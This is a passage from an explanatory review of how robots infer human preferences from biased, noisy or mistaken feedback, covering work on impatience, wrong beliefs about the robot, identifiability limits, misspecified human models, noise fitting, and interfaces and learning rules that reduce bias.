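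A gym membership illustrates a preference reversal. Buying it is worth −1 point now, exercising is worth −16 points one step later, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30 points a step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and delays measured in steps, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point at the start, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 point, so the person doesn't exercise.

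Suppose a robot coach watches this person sign up on Monday and skip the gym on Tuesday. Neither the rewards nor k changed, but a robot that assumes fixed weights and only random errors has to treat one of the choices as a mistake, and a robot that looks for preference drift may conclude that the person stopped caring about fitness overnight. The difference would become clearer over several weeks, because someone who had stopped caring about fitness would also stop signing up, whereas an impatient person would keep signing up and skipping the gym. To notice this, the robot needs to record how far away each reward was when the person made the choice.

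In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that infers impatience and preferences together. Their examples use a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can tempt someone nearby even if the cafe is better overall.

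A character called Alice sets out for a cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store, and she ends up eating there. Alice is "naive", because she plans as if her future self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the store. Both choose each step with a probability given by the noisily rational rule, applied to hyperbolically discounted rewards, and they differ only in how they predict their own later choices.

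The learner starts with many possible descriptions of the person. Each one combines a value for every restaurant, a set of beliefs about which restaurants are open, a level of noise, a value of k, and a type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all). The learner then applies Bayes' rule to the observed route. If Alice had simply wanted donuts, it would have made more sense to go to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. The learner infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them.

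The researchers also gave the learner data on three outings by one person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The learner inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A learner that did not allow for impatience inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with those of people who saw the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the character had accurate information and had chosen the cafe twice before. They found it most plausible that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The learner's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the participants', and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences above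 impatience. For instance, Alice might not have known about the closer donut store, and Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54% thought the character preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the learner's 59%, but the evidence is weak. They report a margin of error of 7 points, whereas the usual 95% margin for 27 people out of 50 is about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result suggests that many people don't just count how often someone chooses each option. All three experiments tested whether the learner reasons as people do about a fictional character. None tested whether it can recover a real person's preferences, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

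### Mistaken beliefs about the robot

A user can also give misleading feedback because they misunderstand what the robot can do. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids a living room that has one. A user who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. If the robot assumes the user understands its limits, it may conclude that the user wants it to go into the living room even if it gets stuck there.

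Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, infers the reward function and the user's beliefs from the same ratings. It represents the beliefs as probabilities of what will happen if the robot takes each action in each situation. It assumes that the user works out what a good robot would do, given these beliefs and their own preferences, and then rates the real robot by how closely it matches. The formula is:

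rating = highest rating × geometric mean of the expected probabilities of the robot's actions

For example, suppose the robot takes three actions that the user expected with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.42, so on a ten-point scale the rating is 4.2. If the user had expected the last action with a probability of 0.9, the rating would have been 8.7. One surprising action can halve the rating, even if it was the right action.

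GeReL starts with a range of guesses about both the weights and the beliefs. It draws samples from this range, calculates the ratings each sample predicts, and compares them with the real ratings. It then shifts its guesses toward the samples that predicted best, and repeats until the guesses stop changing much.

Gong and Zhang first tried this on a 7 × 7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Their simulated user believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. When such a user wants the robot to go up, they expect it to choose "down", and give it a low rating when it correctly chooses "up". A learner that assumes the user understands the actions infers that the user doesn't want it to go up. The two methods based on this assumption learned roughly the opposite of the true rewards. GeReL's error in the rewards was 12.2, compared with 26.7 for a version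 of the same algorithm that assumed the user's beliefs were correct. When the simulated user was wrong about all four directions, the errors were 12.6 and 24.0.

These simulated users never learned from what they saw. A real person who watched the robot go up every time it chose "up" would soon correct their belief, and the method would then have to track a changing belief. Gong and Zhang limited this problem in their study with people by showing each person only seven demonstrations.

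In that study, a robot fetched coffee for someone in an office. If it was raining, the robot could get wet or carry an umbrella, which made it more likely to spill the coffee. Half of the participants saw a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one. After the researchers removed careless responses, 12 people remained in each group. Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

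| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

The researchers made the humanoid less likely to spill, the opposite of what people expected. GeReL inferred from the ratings alone that people expected the humanoid to spill more and cared more about the humanoid getting wet, which matched their answers. The version that assumed their beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

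This result is striking, but it comes from two small groups and a test that was not very demanding. The test mainly checked which group cared more, and random guessing would get that right half the time. The "mistake" was also unusual, because the researchers chose the true spill rates and participants had little except the robot's appearance to judge them by. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) extended the approach from ratings to comparison queries and tested it with simulated people on navigation, moon-landing and locomotion tasks.

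Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of rewards and beliefs can fit the same ratings, so what a robot learns through GeReL depends partly on the assumptions it starts with. For example, a user who gives a low rating to a robot that leaves its umbrella behind may care a lot about the robot getting wet, or may care only a little and think the umbrella poses no risk of a spill.

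## Whether a learner can tell a person's bias from the person's preference

However long a robot watches a person, it cannot work out both what the person wants and how they err without first making assumptions about them. Fairly weak assumptions rule out the worst conclusions, such as that people want the opposite of what they pursue. But these assumptions do not always distinguish a bias from a preference, and researchers have tested them mostly on simulated people.

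### One set of answers, two opposite people

The careful user from the cup example has weights of 5 for clearance and 1 for speed, and picks the detour 88% of the time. A second user might have weights of −5 and −1, meaning they want the cup close to the laptop and the arm slow, but also a b of −1 instead of 1, meaning they tend to pick whichever option they like less. The detour is worth 2 points less to this user instead of 2 points more, but the two minus signs cancel in the formula, so they also pick it 88% of the time. The two users answer every comparison query with the same probabilities. A robot that inferred the second user's weights and acted on them would carry the cup slowly past the edge of the laptop.

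*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's biases. The paper proves that every reward function fits every possible behaviour, given the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour in question. Whatever the robot then does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it a loss of at least half the maximum possible.

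More data doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Asking the person doesn't help either, unless the robot assumes something about how honest and accurate the answers are.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he will win. We could find out which by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then plays sensibly to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative" because it is a judgement about what counts as reasonable, which we cannot get from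 observation.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The obvious reply is that the perverse user is a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has three steps:

- Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a few lines of code. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
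- Some absurd pairs are barely longer than that program. For example, the reward function gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. On this account the person has no biases and wants everything they do, including skipping the gym they paid for.
- Reversing the signs of both the sensible reward function and the sensible planner adds only two minus signs. So the perverse user is about as simple as the careful one.

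They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture and open to doubt. If behaviour comes from a reward function and a set of biases, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, and the sensible pair would then be as short as the absurd ones.

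But that only produces a tie. A strict rule could break the tie, for example by halving the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so that ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. However, which of two programs of nearly equal length is shorter depends on the programming language, and the choice of language should not decide what a person wants, so the argument holds without its weakest step.

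No robot designer takes the perverse user seriously, and the argument gives them no reason to, but ruling this user out is an assumption rather than a discovery. People make similar assumptions about each other and often agree on them, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these would let a robot learn the rest from data. Cases where people disagree are harder. For example, someone who gives up a good path to avoid a 5% risk of a spill may be misjudging the risk, as prospect theory implies, or may just hate spills.

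### What remains open when the robot knows how people err

Some ambiguity remains even if the noisily rational model is exactly right. Suppose a reward function gives a person 3 extra points whenever they enter the kitchen and takes 3 away whenever they leave. On any trip that starts and ends in the hall, the extra points cancel, so the person's choice of route stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term of this kind, which depends on the situation and not on the action. Comparison queries have a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that they reveal only differences in reward, and only among the kinds of options the person has compared.

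The logarithm of how often the person takes each action is one reward function that always fits, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). It is close to the absurd pair above because it treats every habit as something the person wants. It perfectly predicts what the person does in situations the robot has observed, but it may fail in others.

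Observing the person in a second environment can resolve this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. The review adds that some predictions about new situations are the same under every explanation that fits the behaviour, so a robot may not always need to know which explanation is right. But a second environment does not reveal the perverse user, who errs in the same way in every house.

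### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a robot could learn from data how a person plans. In both of their methods, they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In the first, they also assumed that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second, they assumed instead that the person is close to rational, and the robot isn't told what the person wants in any task.

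Both methods represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. In the first method, the network learns the planner from the tasks with known rewards. The robot then freezes the network and, for each remaining task, searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. In the second method, the network first learns to imitate a simulated rational agent. The robot then adjusts the network and the rewards together until the network's output fits the person's behaviour.

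The tests used random 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were twelve simulated people: a rational one, five with biases (two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence), and a noisy version of each. The robot saw how a person would act throughout each of 8,000 mazes, and the first method had the true rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward the robot could earn by acting on what it had inferred. Averaging their results separately for people with and without noise gives:

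| How the robot modelled the person | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumed rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural network, assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned, without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumed rational | 96% | 48% | 72% |

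In the fifth row, the robot made no assumption about rationality. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, yet it predicted people's actions better than any other version. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the rational person's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. So a robot can predict a person well and still be wrong about what they want, and a designer who checks only the predictions won't notice.

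Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the neural network's imprecision outweighs the benefit. The table supports this only for people without noise. For them, the exact planner earned 96%, although it ignored the biases that five of the six people had. The biases did little harm in these mazes, probably because a robot that finds the best square can collect most of the reward, and most of the biased people still headed for that square. For people with noise, the exact planner did far worse than either learned model.

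The gain from learning the bias also came mostly from two people, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. When the robot knew some of the rewards, it earned about 99% for both, compared with 77% and 75% when it assumed noisy rationality. Without known rewards, it earned only 76% and 77%. Assuming that people are close to rational therefore prevented very poor results, but the robot learned this bias only when it knew what people wanted in some tasks. That required 7,000 solved examples, far more than a household robot could collect.

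*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more direct version of the first method. The robot learns to infer the reward from behaviour without first learning a planner and working backwards. It trains on tasks where people know or can label the reward. This avoids having to choose a model of behaviour, but it still requires labelled tasks and people who err in the same way in the other tasks. Sometimes part of the reward is common knowledge. For example, an earlier study cited in the paper used the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle to estimate drivers' skill.

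### How much a wrong model costs

Every model of a person will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model is enough to make the inferred reward badly wrong.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a robot tries to infer whether they like low or high numbers. The person likes low numbers but has an enormous weakness for a tiny range around 1. The robot sees a single pick of 1 and wrongly infers that they like high numbers. If the range is narrow enough, the person almost never picks from it, so the robot's model of how the person chooses is nearly perfect on average and wrong only about the one pick the robot saw. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any task with continuous actions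 and any set of observations. They consider such people unlikely, because the weakness has to lie exactly where the observations fall.

They then prove that the damage is limited under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a weight in the reward function rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. The condition holds in many simple cases. For example, raising the weight on clearance only ever makes the detour more attractive. But it can fail even on a 3 × 3 grid, where Hong and colleagues found a case in which going up is best when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. When the condition holds:

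average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how badly the robot's model predicts the person's actions, and c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the weights. If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.04, the typical error in the weights is at most 0.2. Cutting the divergence to 0.01 halves that limit to 0.1. If people with different weights behave almost identically, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful.

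The limits for specific biases are also loose. For a person with mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions, the limit on the divergence is the size of the mistake times a number that depends on the task. In Hong and colleagues' grids, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that number is 75,000. The theory therefore shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

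The experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the robot's model of the person led to small errors in the reward it inferred, both on three grids and in a game of landing a spacecraft. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated it as the person the robot was learning from. As they gradually changed the robot's model from a near-perfect player to this program, the robot's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. However, the robot had only one number to infer, and its model was approaching the exact program that had produced the data. A designer who has to guess at people's biases can't be sure that a change to the model will make it more accurate.

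Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found much larger losses. They simulated people with several biases and measured how much probability the robot assigned to the true reward function. When the robot treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could end up with a worse estimate of the reward than if it had ignored the person's behaviour altogether. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby small reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

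This seems to conflict with the 96% that the exact planner earned in the mazes because the two studies measured different things. A robot can do well in a maze by finding the best square, even if it is wrong about the others. Chan and colleagues' measure heavily penalises a robot for being confident and wrong about any part of the reward function. Their measure matters more if the robot will use the same reward function in other tasks.

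The robot could avoid most of the damage even with an imperfect model. In many cases, it did much better than with the noisily rational model when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, one where the person values rewards less the later they come and one where they ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

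### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, provided that it models the bias correctly. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two paths, whether it is better by a little or a lot. A noisily rational person picks the better path more often when the difference is larger, so a robot can estimate how strongly they prefer one path from how often they pick the other.

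Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. In a driving simulation, the robot had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. The functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward function was. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. After watching the drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the robot gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, the same as guessing at random. The probability was typically 44% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 50% for those who planned three.

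In small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that a robot could learn preferences better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of every bias they tried except their model of loss aversion. But they compared each bias at its best strength, and many other strengths made the preferences harder to learn. They also gave the robot the exact bias, which no real robot has. The finding therefore shows that modelling a bias can sometimes do more than make up for the harm it causes, but not that real people's biases help robots today.

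### Fitting the noise level

A less ambitious approach keeps the noisily rational model and measures b for each person and each type of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the b that made this feedback most likely.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating b did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a user mistakenly picks an option that is 1 point worse under their true weights, and the robot is comparing those weights with rival weights that make the same option 1 point better. The mistake shifts the odds toward the rival weights by a factor of 2.7 if the robot assumes b is 1, and by a factor of 148 if it assumes b is 5.

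This appears to contradict *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which shows that a wrong noise level just rescales the learned reward function. But a robot can compensate by rescaling only if it can change the overall size of the weights, and Ghosal and colleagues fixed that size. They also gave the robot only five pieces of feedback. If a robot learns from both clumsy demonstrations and careful comparisons, no single rescaling can correct both.

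The noise level also affects which questions the robot should ask. In their simulations, the robot learned more from demonstrations when people were reliable and more from comparisons when they were noisy. Assuming too low a b is not always safe. When simulated people were very reliable at comparisons but poor at demonstrations, a robot that assumed b = 1 for both chose its questions badly.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried fitting b to simulated people who were biased. They scored the robot by its regret, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward function and 1 is as bad as acting at random. The results depended on the bias and on the type of feedback:

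- For demonstrations by short-sighted people, a fitted b gave lower regret than b = 1. It also helped with people who judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment. For people with both biases, regret fell from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a robot that knew the biases exactly.
- For demonstrations by optimists and pessimists, fitting b made little difference.
- For comparisons, the researchers simulated short-sightedness by giving less weight to the later parts of each trajectory. Fitting b helped substantially, but only when the short-sightedness was mild enough for a robot with the true model to recover the reward function.
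- For emergency stops, where the person chooses the point at which the robot should halt, the same short-sightedness left fitting b with only a slight advantage, which was not significant.

Fitting b can help with a bias because it lets the robot give each answer less weight. But it cannot represent the bias, because no positive b makes the worse option more likely to be chosen. In the earlier example, the person adds 0.5 to whichever path comes second. If the better path leads by 0.2 and always comes first, they pick it only 43% of the time. The closest fit is a b of 0, which makes the robot ignore the answers. If the order varies, they pick the better path 55% of the time overall. A b of 0.94 reproduces that figure, because the bias now acts much like noise. Fitting b works best for biases that average out in this way over the questions.

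A good fit is also not a reliable sign that the robot has learned the right reward function. For optimists and pessimists, the best value of b varied from one reward function to another, so a value measured on a known reward function did not apply to an unknown one. For extremely short-sighted people, b was stable and the model matched their behaviour closely, but it did so almost equally well under every reward function the researchers tried.

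In one study, seven people steered a marker across a coloured grid and compared pairs of routes. The steering was deliberately hard, with slippery controls and six moves a second. Fitting b improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture in which the robot chose the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). Fitting b made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the averages count each person's five trials as separate results.

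Participants could also see on the screen how many points each colour was worth. In a kitchen, the researchers would have to ask people to pretend to want something, and people may err differently when they pretend. Ghosal and colleagues call measuring b without such a set-up an open question. A single measurement would also go out of date if the person improved with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on learning people's errors assumes that their behaviour does not change.

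## Reducing bias in the questions asked and in the learning rule

A robot cannot work out a person's biases from behaviour alone, so some researchers try to do without a full model of them. They either change how the robot collects feedback, so that people make fewer systematic errors, or change the learning rule, so that the remaining errors do less damage. Small studies have found benefits from both. However, the evidence that these methods make answers more consistent, or closer to the algorithm's assumptions, is stronger than the evidence that they remove bias.

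### Helping people see what differs

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) began *FARPLS* by studying why people struggle with comparison queries. Twelve people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. They then watched recordings of their own screens and explained their choices.

Many participants didn't know at first what to look for. One thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. The participant then saw the robot pick up a can it had knocked over, and changed how much collisions mattered to them. Participants also missed details, such as a can lightly hitting the table. Several got bored, including one who called the task "incredibly tedious".

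Lyu and colleagues designed an interface to address these problems. It calculates 11 features of each trajectory, including collisions, path length, contact force and power use. It shows very different trajectories first, so that people see the range of possible behaviour early. For each video, it finds the feature furthest from average and charts how both videos compare on it. Buttons take the person to key moments, such as a collision. After every ten or so pairs, the interface repeats an earlier pair. It praises the person if the two answers match and suggests a break if they don't.

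Forty-two people then compared 105 pairs each, plus ten repeats. Half used the new interface, and half used a plain one with two videos and a progress bar. People using the new interface gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs, compared with 79% for those using the plain one (p = 0.005). They took 31 minutes instead of 23, but did not report significantly more mental effort or confidence.

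In interviews, 18 of the 21 people with the plain interface said they had overlooked power use, 14 contact force, and 8 the angle between the gripper and the can. Power use and contact force are not visible in a video. Yet when both groups rated whether they might have missed important details, their averages were almost the same, about 4 out of 7. So people seem to be poor judges of how much they have missed.

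Consistency is a better measure of noise than of bias. Someone who always picks the faster trip and ignores everything else would answer every repeated pair the same way. The interface could also introduce bias, because it highlights unusual features whether or not the person cares about them. A person who had never thought about power use might start to count it because the screen shows a chart of it. The same charts probably appeared with the repeated pairs, which may have prompted people to give the same answers. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward function on the answers or test the parts of the interface separately, so it is unclear whether a robot would learn more from these answers or which part of the interface helped.

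### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Even a careful person can mislead a robot if they judge "better" differently from how the robot's learning rule assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this problem with a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. The van loses 1 point for each white square and 2 for each brick square, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means learning a reward function from people's comparisons.

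Suppose the van is on a white square in the middle of a road. In one direction are three brick squares, a white square and then the destination. In the other direction are only white squares. One clip shows the van driving three squares away from the destination, and another shows it driving three squares toward it. There are two reasonable ways to compare them:

- The score rule, or "partial return", adds up the points within each clip. The van loses 3 points by driving away and 6 by driving toward the destination, so driving away is better.
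- The regret rule asks how many points the van's decisions have cost it, including points it will lose after the clip ends. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 − 1 = 43. The van that drove toward the destination can still get 43, but the other van has to come back and can get only 37. Driving toward the destination is therefore better.

Most algorithms assume the score rule, but earlier research found that people's choices fit the regret rule better. If a person picks the clip that heads toward the destination, an algorithm that assumes the score rule may infer that the person likes brick.

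Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer, instead of the usual solution of changing the algorithm's model of the person. In the first experiment, they displayed each clip's score or regret next to it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice questions with feedback. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the score rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the regret rule.

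The researchers had taught everyone the point values, so they could check how often people's choices matched each rule:

| Intervention | Target rule | Match without it | Match with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Score | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score | 60.0% | 86.3% |
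| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Score | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity worked for both rules, but a real robot couldn't do this because it would already need to know the reward function. Training people worked for both rules in the same game, but only training in the score rule carried over to a new game with different rewards. People trained in the regret rule found it harder to focus in the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect these participants were tired. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for the score rule. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people toward its target rule, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved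 people toward a rule it wasn't meant to encourage.

The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treated each person's 50 or so answers as independent. The researchers also excluded many people who failed comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of the 60 in the main rewording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in the untrained group but only 1 of the 11 who had learned the regret rule, so these groups may have differed in more than their training. The question also changed with the training. People who had learned the score rule had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is closer to doing arithmetic than to stating a preference.

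The training may have removed a bias, or it may just have taught people to give answers that suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the training changed how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. An algorithm has to interpret answers by some rule, so it will learn more accurately if people answer by the same rule. They add that even a designer with a perfect model of how people naturally answer might want them to follow a particular rule, because some rules make learning easier. They also considered whether people had only learned the point values better. If so, the group that learned them best should have given the answers that fitted both rules best, but each group's answers generally fitted its own target rule best.

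The reply is convincing as long as the person can apply the rule to what they really want. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the point values. Someone at home has no such list, and may not be able to separate how good a clip is from where it seems to be heading. People trained in the score rule also said they agreed with it less often, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in the regret rule. They were probably giving some answers they thought were wrong. The interventions also did not address other biases. For example, a person can apply either rule perfectly and still give too much weight to a 5% risk of a spill.

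In most of the experiments, reward functions learned from the answers of people influenced to follow the algorithm's rule led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from ordinary answers. In the original game, however, the algorithm that assumes the score rule did poorly with answers from people trained in that rule, though it did well with answers from people trained in the regret rule. Adding the same number of points to every move leaves the difference in score between two clips of equal length unchanged, so this algorithm can't determine from such clips whether driving earns or loses points. It needs comparisons in which one clip ends early, and the data contained few of these. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial answers to comparisons of this kind, the results improved.

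Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that robots might eventually ask both kinds of question. Together, the answers contain more information than either does alone. In the case of a lottery, an answer based on the score rule shows that winning is better than losing, and one based on the regret rule shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Varying the order and the starting point

Some biases depend on how a question is presented, and designers can counter these without changing how people think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order of the two clips in each pair in their training and rewording experiments. They also copied every answer with the two clips swapped, so that the algorithm would not learn an effect of order. Copying is a weaker safeguard because the noisily rational formula has no term for position, so the copies add no new information. If the detour had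 always come second, the copied answers would favour it just as much as the originals, so designers have to randomise the order when they show the person the question.

Anchoring is harder to avoid. When people adjust an estimate step by step, they tend to stop too close to where they started. Jiang and Wang (2018) faced this problem in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*. (Regret theory, unlike the regret rule above, is about how the emotion of regret affects choices.) In a simulated warehouse, participants chose between a robot that might drop an item and a human worker who never would but whose time cost money. To build their model, Jiang and Wang needed the robot's success rate at which each person liked the two options equally.

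Jiang and Wang looked for a person's point of indifference from both sides. For example, suppose the true point is 80%. Starting at 95% and working down, the person might stop at 84%. Starting at 50% and working up, they might stop at 74%. The average is 79%, which is closer than either answer. The errors cancel completely only if they are the same size, and Jiang and Wang claim only that averaging removes at least part of the effect.

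The researchers also kept the cost of a dropped item between 90% and 100% of a fixed maximum, because people's choices can change with the range of amounts they see. The screen showed both costs and probabilities as bar charts so that neither stood out. It also showed each option's average cost, because people in pilot tests had tried to work it out in their heads. This saved effort but may have encouraged people to rely on averages more than they otherwise would.

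Jiang and Wang analysed data from 12 graduate students. Their model predicted 77% of choices in a separate set of questions, while the students gave the same answer 72% of the time when they saw those questions again. The model therefore predicted the students' choices about as well as their own earlier answers did. But the study had no comparison group without the precautions, so it doesn't show that any of them reduced bias.

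### A learning rule that tolerates bad corrections

Better questions are of little use when a person grabs a moving arm and pushes too hard. The correction rule described earlier changes the weights after every push, so if the user overcorrects, the robot may alternate between avoiding an object and approaching it. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) designed a learning rule to prevent this. They treat learning as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. The state is the robot's estimate of the weights, and the goal is for it to settle at the true weights.

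Their method begins with a test of whether an update brings the estimate closer to the truth. Call the true weights minus the current estimate the "error", and the change that the robot makes to its estimate the "update". The squared error shrinks if:

(size of update)² < 2 × (error · update)

The dot means multiplying the error by the update for each weight and adding up the results. For an example with one weight, suppose the true weight on clearance is 5 and the robot's estimate is 1, so the error is 4. A moderate push that raises the estimate by 3 meets the condition, because 3² = 9 is less than 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. The new estimate is 4, which is only 1 away from the true weight. A hard shove that raises the estimate by 9 fails, because 9² = 81 is more than 2 × 4 × 9 = 72. The new estimate is 10, so the error grows from 4 to 5. Mehta and colleagues call the set of human actions that meet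 the condition a "basin of attraction", and their method is designed to enlarge it.

It does this by adding a correction term to the original update. A neural network calculates this term, and the designer trains it before the robot meets anyone:

1. The computer draws a possible set of true weights from a list of likely preferences, called a prior.
2. It works out the action that would best teach those weights to a robot with the original learning rule.
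3. It adds a random deviation to the action, to imitate an imperfect person.
4. It checks whether the corrected update would pass the test above, and by how much.
5. It adjusts the network so that as many updates as possible pass, by as wide a margin as possible.

The robot then uses the trained network with real people, without knowing their true weights. In an example with a cup and a laptop, a robot using the original rule could draw opposite conclusions from two nearly identical pushes. With the correction term, one whole range of pushes taught the robot to avoid the laptop, and the opposite range taught it to ignore the laptop.

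Mehta and colleagues limited the correction to the size of the original update, so it can double an update or cancel it, but can't reverse it. If a person pushes in completely the wrong direction, the correction can at most make the robot ignore the push.

They tested the method in two simulations. In one, a robot car had to predict whether 250 simulated drivers behind it would change lanes. In the other, 100 simulated people corrected a robot arm that had to reach for or avoid a cup and a plate. They trained the network on simulated people who made random errors but had no bias, then tested it with more noise, with a consistent bias in people's actions, and with preferences that the prior did not include.

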